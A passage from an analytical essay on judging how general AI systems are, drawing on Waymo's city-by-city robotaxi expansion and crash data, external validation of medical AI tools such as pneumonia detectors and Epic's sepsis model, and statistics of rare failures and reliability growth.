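The amount of work that the next city needs is the best single sign of how close Waymo is to general capability.

In Denver the process took about a year. Waymo said in September 2025 that its cars would arrive that autumn. They first drove with specialists behind the wheel, while the company checked their performance on local streets and met the emergency services. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon remove the specialists and carry its own employees (Waymo, 2026). Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* reports that public rides began on 1 September, less than two months later. Waymo admits people from a waiting list first and opens to everyone afterwards. Freeways come later still. In Dallas, Waymo planned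 driverless freeway tests as the final step before offering those routes to the public.

Measured by dates, Waymo's expansion is speeding up. It opened its first public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, was operating in five cities in November 2025, and had added ten more by the middle of September 2026. In February it opened Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day, its first launch in several cities at once, according to *Ready to Ride* (2026). Going from the first invited riders to everyone then took more than five months in Dallas and Houston, but less than three in Nashville, which started in April.

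How quickly Waymo opens cities is only an indirect measure of the work involved, however. The company raised $16 billion in February 2026, and with that much money it can open cities faster by assigning more people to each one. It can also start with a small service, as it did in Las Vegas. Better measures would be the staff hours spent on each city, the miles driven there before the specialists stopped riding in the cars, and the number of software changes engineers made for local reasons. Waymo's launch announcements don't include any of these figures.

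Still, the work per city has probably fallen. A company that had to rebuild its system for each city would struggle to launch in four on the same day, as Waymo did, and Waymo is also moving the system to new vehicles, such as the Hyundai Ioniq 5. How much the work has fallen is unknown. Even a drop from two years of engineering to two months would leave two months of work for every new city.

### Tesla's route

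Tesla has tried to avoid most of that cost from the start. Its cars rely on cameras and use neither lidar nor the detailed maps that Waymo prepares. The version it sells to car owners, called "Full Self-Driving", works on most American roads, but a person must supervise it constantly. If this approach worked without supervision, Tesla would need little more than cars, permits and a depot to start service in a new city.

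Tesla has run a taxi service in Austin since June 2025, but its driverless fleet is still small. It had a few dozen of its purpose-built Cybercab taxis on the road in September 2026, according to Clubic, although Nevada had authorised it to run up to 5,000 vehicles around Las Vegas. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

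Tesla also gives its remote staff more power. In its letter to Markey, Tesla wrote that these staff can nudge a car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it. They may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it, so remote driving replaces some roadside help. An audit that recorded only "remote assistance" for both companies would miss this difference.

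No company has yet shown that one system can drive almost anywhere without anyone's help. Tesla's system covers far more roads than Waymo's, but with a person in the driver's seat on nearly all of them. Waymo has removed that person in parts of fifteen cities. Adding the two companies' strengths together would overstate what either system has been shown to do.

### Is self-driving solved?

Sceptics mainly complain, as Brooks did, that people still do part of the job. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead the AI team behind Tesla's driver-assistance system, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the companies haven't really removed the person, only moved them out of passengers' sight. He also expects each further gain in reliability to take about as much work as the last.

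This description is partly right, and the blackout showed what happens when the hidden workers can't keep up. But the argument that little has changed is wrong, because a company that had only moved its drivers to desks would still need one for every car. Waymo had one agent on duty for every 43 cars, and those agents were answering questions rather than driving.

A second complaint is that Waymo picked a few easy places and spent years fitting its cars to them. That was a reasonable reading when it had opened in five cities in five years, but it is much weaker now that Waymo has added ten more in ten months. In its February letter, Waymo reported six cities, 3,000 cars and 400,000 trips a week. It now operates in two and a half times as many cities, but its fleet has grown only somewhat and its weekly trips by about a quarter. Most of the new cities are still small additions to a service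 that does most of its business in California.

The expansion also provides little evidence about the entries that didn't improve. Ten more cities of mostly mild-weather driving on surface streets are good evidence about that kind of driving but weak evidence about snow, and the freeway record got worse in the same months. It is now defensible to call driverless taxis "solved" for ordinary city streets in decent weather with remote help available, provided that the speaker includes those conditions. Without them the claim is false, and the clearest evidence against it is Waymo's decision to leave freeways even in states that hadn't asked it to.

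## Testing in settings the system has not seen

Before Waymo opens in a new city, its engineers map the streets and test there for months, so good results may partly reflect that preparation. An *unseen-setting test* rules out this explanation by using only settings that played no part in building or tuning the system. Medicine offers some of the clearest examples, because hospitals treat the same diseases but differ in their machines and patients, and their records later show who was actually ill.

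### Why held-back cases are not enough

The builders of a medical AI tool usually train it on most of a large collection of past cases and hold back the rest for a test. This test exposes a tool that has only memorised its training cases, but not one that relies on a local quirk, because the held-back cases have the same quirk.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed how much testing in new settings can matter. The researchers gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained image-recognition software to detect pneumonia using NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and tested it only on images kept out of training.

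The main measure was the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1.

| Source of the training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
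| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The software trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Strangely, it also did much better on the two hospitals' images pooled together than on either hospital's images alone, even though the images were the same.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.861 on the pooled test. Zech and colleagues also trained software to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

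They then tested whether this shortcut was to blame by building training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. When 5% of the X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, the software scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the shares were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641, so someone who looked only at the pooled test would have picked the version that did worse in Indiana.

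The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 patients' images there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. With so few cases, the scores of the two single-hospital versions may also have dropped more in Indiana than the study could detect. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia that a radiologist had only mentioned as a possibility, so part of the gap between hospitals may come from the labels. The version with the biggest drop still had the best score in Indiana, so a hospital there choosing among the three should compare their Indiana scores rather than how far each score fell.

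### How to split the data and run the test

The remedy is to hold back whole settings for testing. If the tool is meant for hospitals that supplied no data, the builders should keep entire hospitals out of training. If it is meant for next year's patients, they should train on earlier years and test on later ones. If they have only a few sites, they can train on all but one, test on that one, and repeat until they have tested on each one.

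How the data are split can change the result a good deal. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested software that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on held-back patients from the original collection and 0.67 on a second, partly later collection from the same institution. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* describes software that recognises Parkinson's disease from handwriting. When a whole language was held back from training, its balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65%, where guessing gets 50%. But the same review lists several brain-scan tools that performed almost as well at a new site.

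A sound test has four steps:

1. *Choose the settings before looking at any results.* They should include the difficult kinds that the claim covers. A team that tries ten hospitals and reports the best five has measured its own selection.
2. *Freeze the system.* Nobody retrains it or moves its alarm threshold after seeing the new data. If engineers use a hospital's results to improve the tool, that hospital has become part of the tuning and they need another one.
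3. *Use the same standard everywhere.* "Ill" has to mean the same thing at each site, and the same thing as in the figures that the developer published.
4. *Report every setting, including the worst, beside the average.* A patient goes to one hospital, and an average can hide the fact that the tool fails there.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals started using it.

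In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alarms in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

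The move to a new hospital does not explain the whole gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the clinician had acted. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. He argued that billing codes alone identify sepsis imprecisely, and that a definition based on them isn't the one that matters clinically to hospitals or patients.

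Later tests suggest that the Epic sepsis model's performance also depends on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Its AUC in outside tests has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

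Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, using one definition of sepsis throughout. Its scores ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and it outperformed the first version at all four systems. Testing it only in Michigan or only at MetroHealth would have been misleading.

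This evaluation did not test the model in unseen settings, because all four health systems had tuned it on their own past patients before switching it on. The results therefore don't show how it would perform without tuning. Even after tuning, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a Michigan hospital using Emory's threshold would have missed many more cases. Local tuning is sensible for a hospital, but a tool that needs it at each site falls short of general capability.

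### From five sites to a sixth

Suppose a company tests a frozen tool at five hospitals that it chose in advance, each with 200 patients who have the disease. The numbers are invented. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the tool finds.

| Hospital | Ill patients | Found by the tool | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| B | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| C | 200 | 182 | 91% |
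| D | 200 | 178 | 89% |
| E | 200 | 148 | 74% |
| All five | 1,000 | 880 | 88% |

The company might announce that its tool finds 88% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 90%. If each patient counts as a separate piece of evidence, that interval is correct for more patients at the same five hospitals. Someone who runs a sixth hospital wants to know how much the tool's results differ between hospitals, and the company's thousand patients provide only five observations of that.

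With 200 patients per hospital, chance alone would typically move a hospital's figure by two or three points. That could explain the differences among A, B, C and D, but not the result at E, which is 14 points below the average.

If each hospital counts as one observation, the standard deviation between them is about 8 points. The usual formula for the range in which a single new observation should fall, 95% of the time, is

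88 ± 2.78 × 8.0 × √(1 + 1/5)

where 2.78 is the multiplier for five observations. The result is roughly 64% to 112%. No tool can find 112% of cases, so the formula's assumption that hospitals follow a bell curve is plainly a poor fit here, but the lower end is a fair warning.

A simpler argument doesn't depend on a bell curve. If the company picks the sixth hospital in the same way as the first five, each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the new one does worse than E is one in six. To bring that chance down to one in twenty, the company would have to test 19 hospitals, since testing another 10,000 patients at the original five wouldn't lower it.

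The company can say that its tool found 88% of cases on average and 74% at the worst site, and that a sixth, similar hospital has about a one-in-six chance of a result below 74%. If the first five hospitals treated only adults, that estimate doesn't apply to a children's hospital. The company's most useful next step would be to find out why the tool did worse at hospital E. If the cause was an old scanner, the sixth hospital can check whether it has the same model.

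Real data can show an even wider spread. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* pools nine studies that tested software for diagnosing lupus on independent patients. Average sensitivity was 90%, with a confidence interval of 77% to 96%, but the range predicted for a new comparable study was 32% to 99%. The nine studies tested different tools, so this spread reflects differences between tools as well as sites. Still, a buyer who saw only the 90% average would not know how much the results could vary.

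### How radiology tools do at new hospitals

Diagnostic tools in radiology typically seem to lose little performance when tested outside their home data, though some lose a lot. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies from 2022 to 2025 that tested a tool both on its home data and elsewhere. They screened 318 titles and abstracts and rejected 211 of them for having no outside test. Only six studies met all their conditions, with a median AUC loss of about 0.03.

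The worst case involved software that detects broken necks on CT scans. At a new site with older patients, it still found about 86% of fractures, but it wrongly flagged 30% of patients without a fracture, up from 6%. The study included only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so the exact figures might differ with more patients.

Six studies are too few to show what is typical. Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* describes an earlier and much larger review, which covered 86 algorithms. More than 80% of them did worse on outside data, and 24% did substantially worse. The newer tools may be better, or the six may be unusually good. Suleman and colleagues noticed smaller losses where developers had trained on data from several hospitals, which would fit the first explanation.

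A tool can be less accurate in practice than in testing and still be useful. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) combined 45 studies of software for detecting bleeding in the brain. Sensitivity was 7–8% lower in clinical use than on benchmark data, yet the time from arrival to a treatment decision fell from 92 to 68 minutes. But *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a prospective study, one that follows patients as they arrive, in which such software improved neither detection nor speed.

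Published evidence probably also overstates how well the products work. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) examined 173 products on sale in Europe in 2023. A third had no supporting peer-reviewed paper. Of the 421 papers published since the previous count in 2020, 45% were independent of the seller and 41% used data from more than one centre.

### Whether old scores predict new ones

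Testing a system in settings it has not seen takes time and money, so it would help if ordinary test scores could predict the results. Two well-known papers from the early 2020s seem to disagree about whether they can.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found an encouraging pattern across many image-recognition models. It compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on data from new conditions, such as satellite pictures and wildlife photographs from elsewhere. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, the models fall close to a line. This held for models with different designs and different amounts of training.

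Even when models' scores in two settings rise together, the scores can be much lower in the new setting. Imagine three models that score 80%, 85% and 90% in the original setting and 60%, 67% and 74% in a new one. The best model is still the best, but it has lost 16 points. The pattern helps a buyer rank models, but it can predict a new model's score only after somebody has tested other models in the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial solution. How often pairs of models agree with each other can follow a similar linear pattern across settings, and a hospital can measure agreement on scans that no doctor has labelled.

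Miller and colleagues also found that the pattern was weaker in some cases, including on a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, the example closest to medical practice.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same training process can produce many models that score equally well on held-back cases but behave differently in use. The only difference in how they were trained may be something as arbitrary as the random numbers that training started from. The data allow several ways of getting the right answers, and an ordinary test can't show which one a model has learned.

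The two findings are compatible because the line describes a trend from poor models to good ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with the same score. When accuracy in the original setting rises from 80% to 90%, it usually rises in other settings too, but two models that both score 90% in the original setting can perform differently elsewhere.

Newer work makes the optimistic reading harder to rely on. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that errors in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can reverse the trend, so that models with better scores on data from the original setting do worse elsewhere. The pneumonia software behaved similarly when its developers strengthened the shortcut. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, nine neural networks for detecting heart murmurs had similar AUCs on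 the original dataset, from about 0.82 to 0.90, but differed sharply on two outside datasets. Size gave no advantage on the original dataset, where a network with 30 million parameters scored slightly below one with a million.

Those networks are far smaller than today's general AI models, so it isn't safe to assume that either pattern carries over. It is also harder to compare a large model's performance in familiar and new settings, because developers train these models on much of the internet and rarely publish a full list of the training data. Outsiders often can't tell whether a setting is new to the model, which is one reason general models need their own tests.

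### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, in The New Republic's version, that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling.

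At the time, there was almost no evidence about how well such software worked at new hospitals. Two years later, Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested this.

The ten years are now up, and radiologists are in short supply. Their number in the United States has grown by about 10% over the decade, their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers had 7,469 openings in May 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Government forecasters expect radiology jobs to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). The Bay Area is also short of 600 imaging technologists (Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*), but they operate the scanners and don't interpret the images, so that shortage has little bearing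 on what Hinton said.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction that software would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The job figures show that the advice was bad. The figures are weaker evidence about the prediction, because Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Radiologists would keep that work even if software did it better. They also spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis.

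The software's narrow abilities are the better evidence against the prediction. US regulators had cleared 1,357 AI medical devices by December 2025, including 1,041 for radiology. But most radiology models looked for one condition in one type of image (Gans, 2025), so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. The radiology clearances therefore represent many separate narrow deployments. There is even less evidence that the devices improve patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 review, reports that only three had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes.

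Hinton has conceded part of this. In 2025 he said that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In June 2026 he went further and called it a bad prediction, according to Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said that cheaper readings had led to more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans "in the end". That may well happen, but the new forecast can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline.

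## Counting rare failures: how much evidence reliability takes

A test on 200 patients can distinguish a tool that finds 94% of cases from one that finds 74%. But 200 uses are too few to distinguish a machine that fails once in a thousand uses from one that fails once in a million, because both will probably get through them without a failure. That difference matters a great deal in a car. The fourth step is therefore to work out how much use would reveal the failures that matter, and whether the system has had that much.

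### The rule of three

Suppose a system has come through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely the clean record, and statisticians usually rule out any rate that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

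p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000.

A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a failure late in a test can increase the number of trials a claim requires by more than half. The trials also have to come from the settings the claim covers.

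### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, a US policy research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. It started from the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

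Less serious harm takes far less driving to measure. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites RAND's figures of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the same calculation, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough, or about 1.6 million without a crash.

The 275-million-mile test is hard to pass, even for a good system. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe 74% of the time. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would need to drive roughly 5 billion miles to demonstrate the difference.

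Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove self-driving cars safe before they went on sale, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries. They were right, but Waymo has since accumulated its miles by carrying passengers. Its driverless total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million at the end of June 2026. At that pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 5 billion would take about 25 years.

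Waymo's total is now close to RAND's number, but it doesn't settle the question of deaths, because there was at least one death in those miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and an oncoming car then hit the rider, who died. Few people would blame the Waymo car, but the human death rate also includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. It also includes deaths on freeways and country roads, where Waymo does little of its driving. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of fatalities.

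Engineers don't start from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers from a researcher who had reworked RAND's problem with colleagues, argues that it is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. Suppose a new car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate. Someone who begins 50% sure of the lower rate should be 89% sure after 100 million miles without a death. Someone who begins only 10% sure should be 47% sure. The evidence from before the launch still matters, because these two people have very different confidence in the car even after seeing the same record.

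### What the crash comparisons show

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed study of this kind that Waymo lists, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares the crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA with police records of human crashes and state estimates of the miles people drive. It also divides the crashes into eleven types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes.

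Waymo's data hub applies the same methods to the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The table gives the main results from both. The IIHS rates per mile come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

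| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Who compared them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that a person would typically report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | IIHS |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | Waymo |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | Waymo |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | Waymo |

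Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected from its benchmark. That difference is too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

The IIHS study is smaller but independent. Its researchers took the crash reports that driverless-car companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, while the companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers judged which of the remaining 736 crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. Only 22% met that standard. Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles in four cities.

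With 64 crashes, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. That range accounts only for chance, and the researchers' judgements about which crashes a person would report add more uncertainty. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

San Francisco has the weakest result of the three larger markets in the IIHS study but the strongest of all in Waymo's data, with 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The studies count different crashes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. The human benchmarks also vary a lot between cities. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but its benchmarks for human drivers there are 6.71 and 2.49.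 The percentage for a single city therefore mostly reflects how badly people there drive, or how thoroughly the police record crashes.

Some critics say the comparison unfairly favors Waymo because ordinary traffic includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that the figures mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Insurance claims partly answer these objections. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, many of which have such braking. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody records how many miles they drive.

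All these comparisons hold only inside Waymo's operating domain. The hub leaves out freeways, and its cities had no appreciable snow. When Waymo keeps its cars off the road in a storm, the storm adds no crashes or miles to the data, so the crash rate can't show how the cars would have performed. The hub also doesn't adjust for time of day, although Waymo researchers found that human crash rates on surface streets peak between midnight and 4 a.m. The hub therefore understates the taxis' advantage if they drive more at night than other cars do, and overstates it if they drive less.

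Even inside the domain, a local record with no failures may be too short to show reliability. The hub reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Atlanta and Los Angeles, because Waymo had none in either city. But it had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, so by the rule of three its true rate there could be as high as 0.35 per million miles. That is above the human benchmark of 0.22, so the evidence is inconclusive. In Los Angeles it had driven 67 million miles, which lowers the bound to 0.045, well below the benchmark of 0.15, and makes the evidence for a reduction strong.

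The hub's totals also combine results from several years of software versions. That is reasonable for measuring the effect on road safety so far, but a new release could perform better or worse than the combined record.

Injury rates don't count failures without a crash. A taxi that stops in a flood or drives into a coned-off freeway lane usually hurts nobody, so incidents like those of 2026 hardly affect the rate. Philip Koopman similarly complains in the Infobae article that overall safety figures can play down unusual situations and traffic jams.

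Outsiders can't calculate such rates for Waymo's rivals, because those companies don't publish their driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method can show that an unusually small share of a company's crashes happen at intersections, but not whether its total number of crashes is high or low for the miles it drives.

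### Estimating what nobody has met yet

A crash rate measures only crashes that have already happened. The floods and blackouts of the past year are *rare cases*, situations that are each uncommon but together account for a lasting share of failures. It is possible to estimate how often new rare cases will occur, even though nobody can list them in advance.

Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is

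number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases

Suppose a robotaxi company sorts 10,000 requests for remote help by kind. Blocked lanes appear thousands of times, while 150 kinds, such as escaped goats in the street, appear only once each. The chance that the next request is of a kind not yet seen is about 150/10,000, or 1.5%.

We can see why by treating any one request in the log as if it hadn't happened yet. It would be of a new kind only if no other request in the log were of the same kind. That is true of 150 of the 10,000 requests, so 1.5% is a fair estimate of the chance that the next request will be of a new kind. About 15 of the next 1,000 requests should be of kinds that the company has not seen.

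The estimate also shows whether more use is helping. If the log grew to 100,000 requests and 900 kinds had appeared only once, the chance of something new would be 0.9%, still more than half of what it was with a tenth as many requests.

The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts the requests. If "animal in the road" is one kind, the goats are not a new kind. Clusters can also distort the estimate. If forty cars request help during one flood, floods look familiar even though the company has seen only one. Counting separate events instead of requests avoids that mistake. The estimate covers only how often new kinds appear, not how much harm they do.

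The estimate assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, so it fails when the system enters a new setting. A log from San Francisco contains no snow, so snow adds nothing to the count of kinds seen once, and the estimate would still be 1.5% just before a taxi's first blizzard. Suppose that 10% of requests in a new city involve snow and that 40% of those are of new kinds. The true chance of a new kind would then be about 5.4%, more than three times the estimate.

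### The cost of each further nine

Engineers count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine divides the failure rate by ten. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy called self-driving a "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He recalled that a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014 had made him think the technology was very close.

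He estimated that Tesla made "maybe three nines or two nines" of progress during his five years there, or about two years for each. This is an experienced engineer's rough impression, not a measurement, but it explains how a demonstration can look finished a decade before the product does, since each nine takes as long as the one before and removes far fewer failures.

Engineers have studied this process, which they call reliability growth, since at least the 1960s. J. T. Duane of General Electric plotted the failure records of several machines while engineers were still fixing them, and found that the time between failures grew as a power of accumulated use:

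M = c × T^a

where M is the average time between failures, T is the total use so far, c is a constant and a measures how fast the machine improves. To make M ten times longer, T has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/a). If a is 0.4, that is 10^2.5, or about 316. A machine that fails every 1,000 hours after 10,000 hours of total use would need about 3 million hours to reach one failure in 10,000 hours, and a billion to reach one in 100,000. The exponent matters a great deal, since a tenfold gain takes 100 times the use if a is 0.5 and over 2,000 times if it is 0.3.

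This seems much slower than Karpathy's rule, but Karpathy was counting work and Duane was counting use, so the two can agree if use grows fast enough. With an exponent of 0.4, each nine takes 8.3 doublings of total use, so a fleet whose total doubles at a steady pace gains a nine at regular intervals. Waymo's total more than doubled in the nine months to June 2026, from 127 million miles to 271 million. If that pace continued and Duane's model held with this exponent, each nine would take a little under six years. If the fleet stopped growing, the next nine would take centuries. Waymo's real exponent isn't public, so these figures only illustrate how much depends on growth.

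Duane's curve also assumes that engineers find the cause of each failure and fix it. Improvement slows when a fix misses part of the problem, as Waymo's first fix for construction zones apparently did. Moving into a new setting can also undo some of the improvement.

A new design could also improve faster than the curve. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which today's large AI models already have, so using AI in a new field might be like taking a finished robotaxi to another city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because the models still make many mistakes and nobody knows exactly how much of those abilities they provide without further work.

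### AI agents and long tasks

An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. METR, a research organisation, measures agents by their *task-length horizon*, which is the length of the tasks they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take humans. It usually reports the horizon for 50% success. Much useful work needs 99% success, and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon.

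Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is always the same if it hasn't failed yet. That is what one would expect if a long task were a chain of small ones and a mistake in any of them ruined the whole. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

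S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that has a 50% chance with one day's work has a 25% chance with two. The length it can do with success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). For 99% this is about h/69, and for 99.9% about h/693. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours could do seven-minute tasks with 99% reliability, or 42-second tasks with 99.9%.

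Ord combined this with METR's finding that horizons were doubling every seven months. On that trend, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each further nine takes two more years. That is close to the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla.

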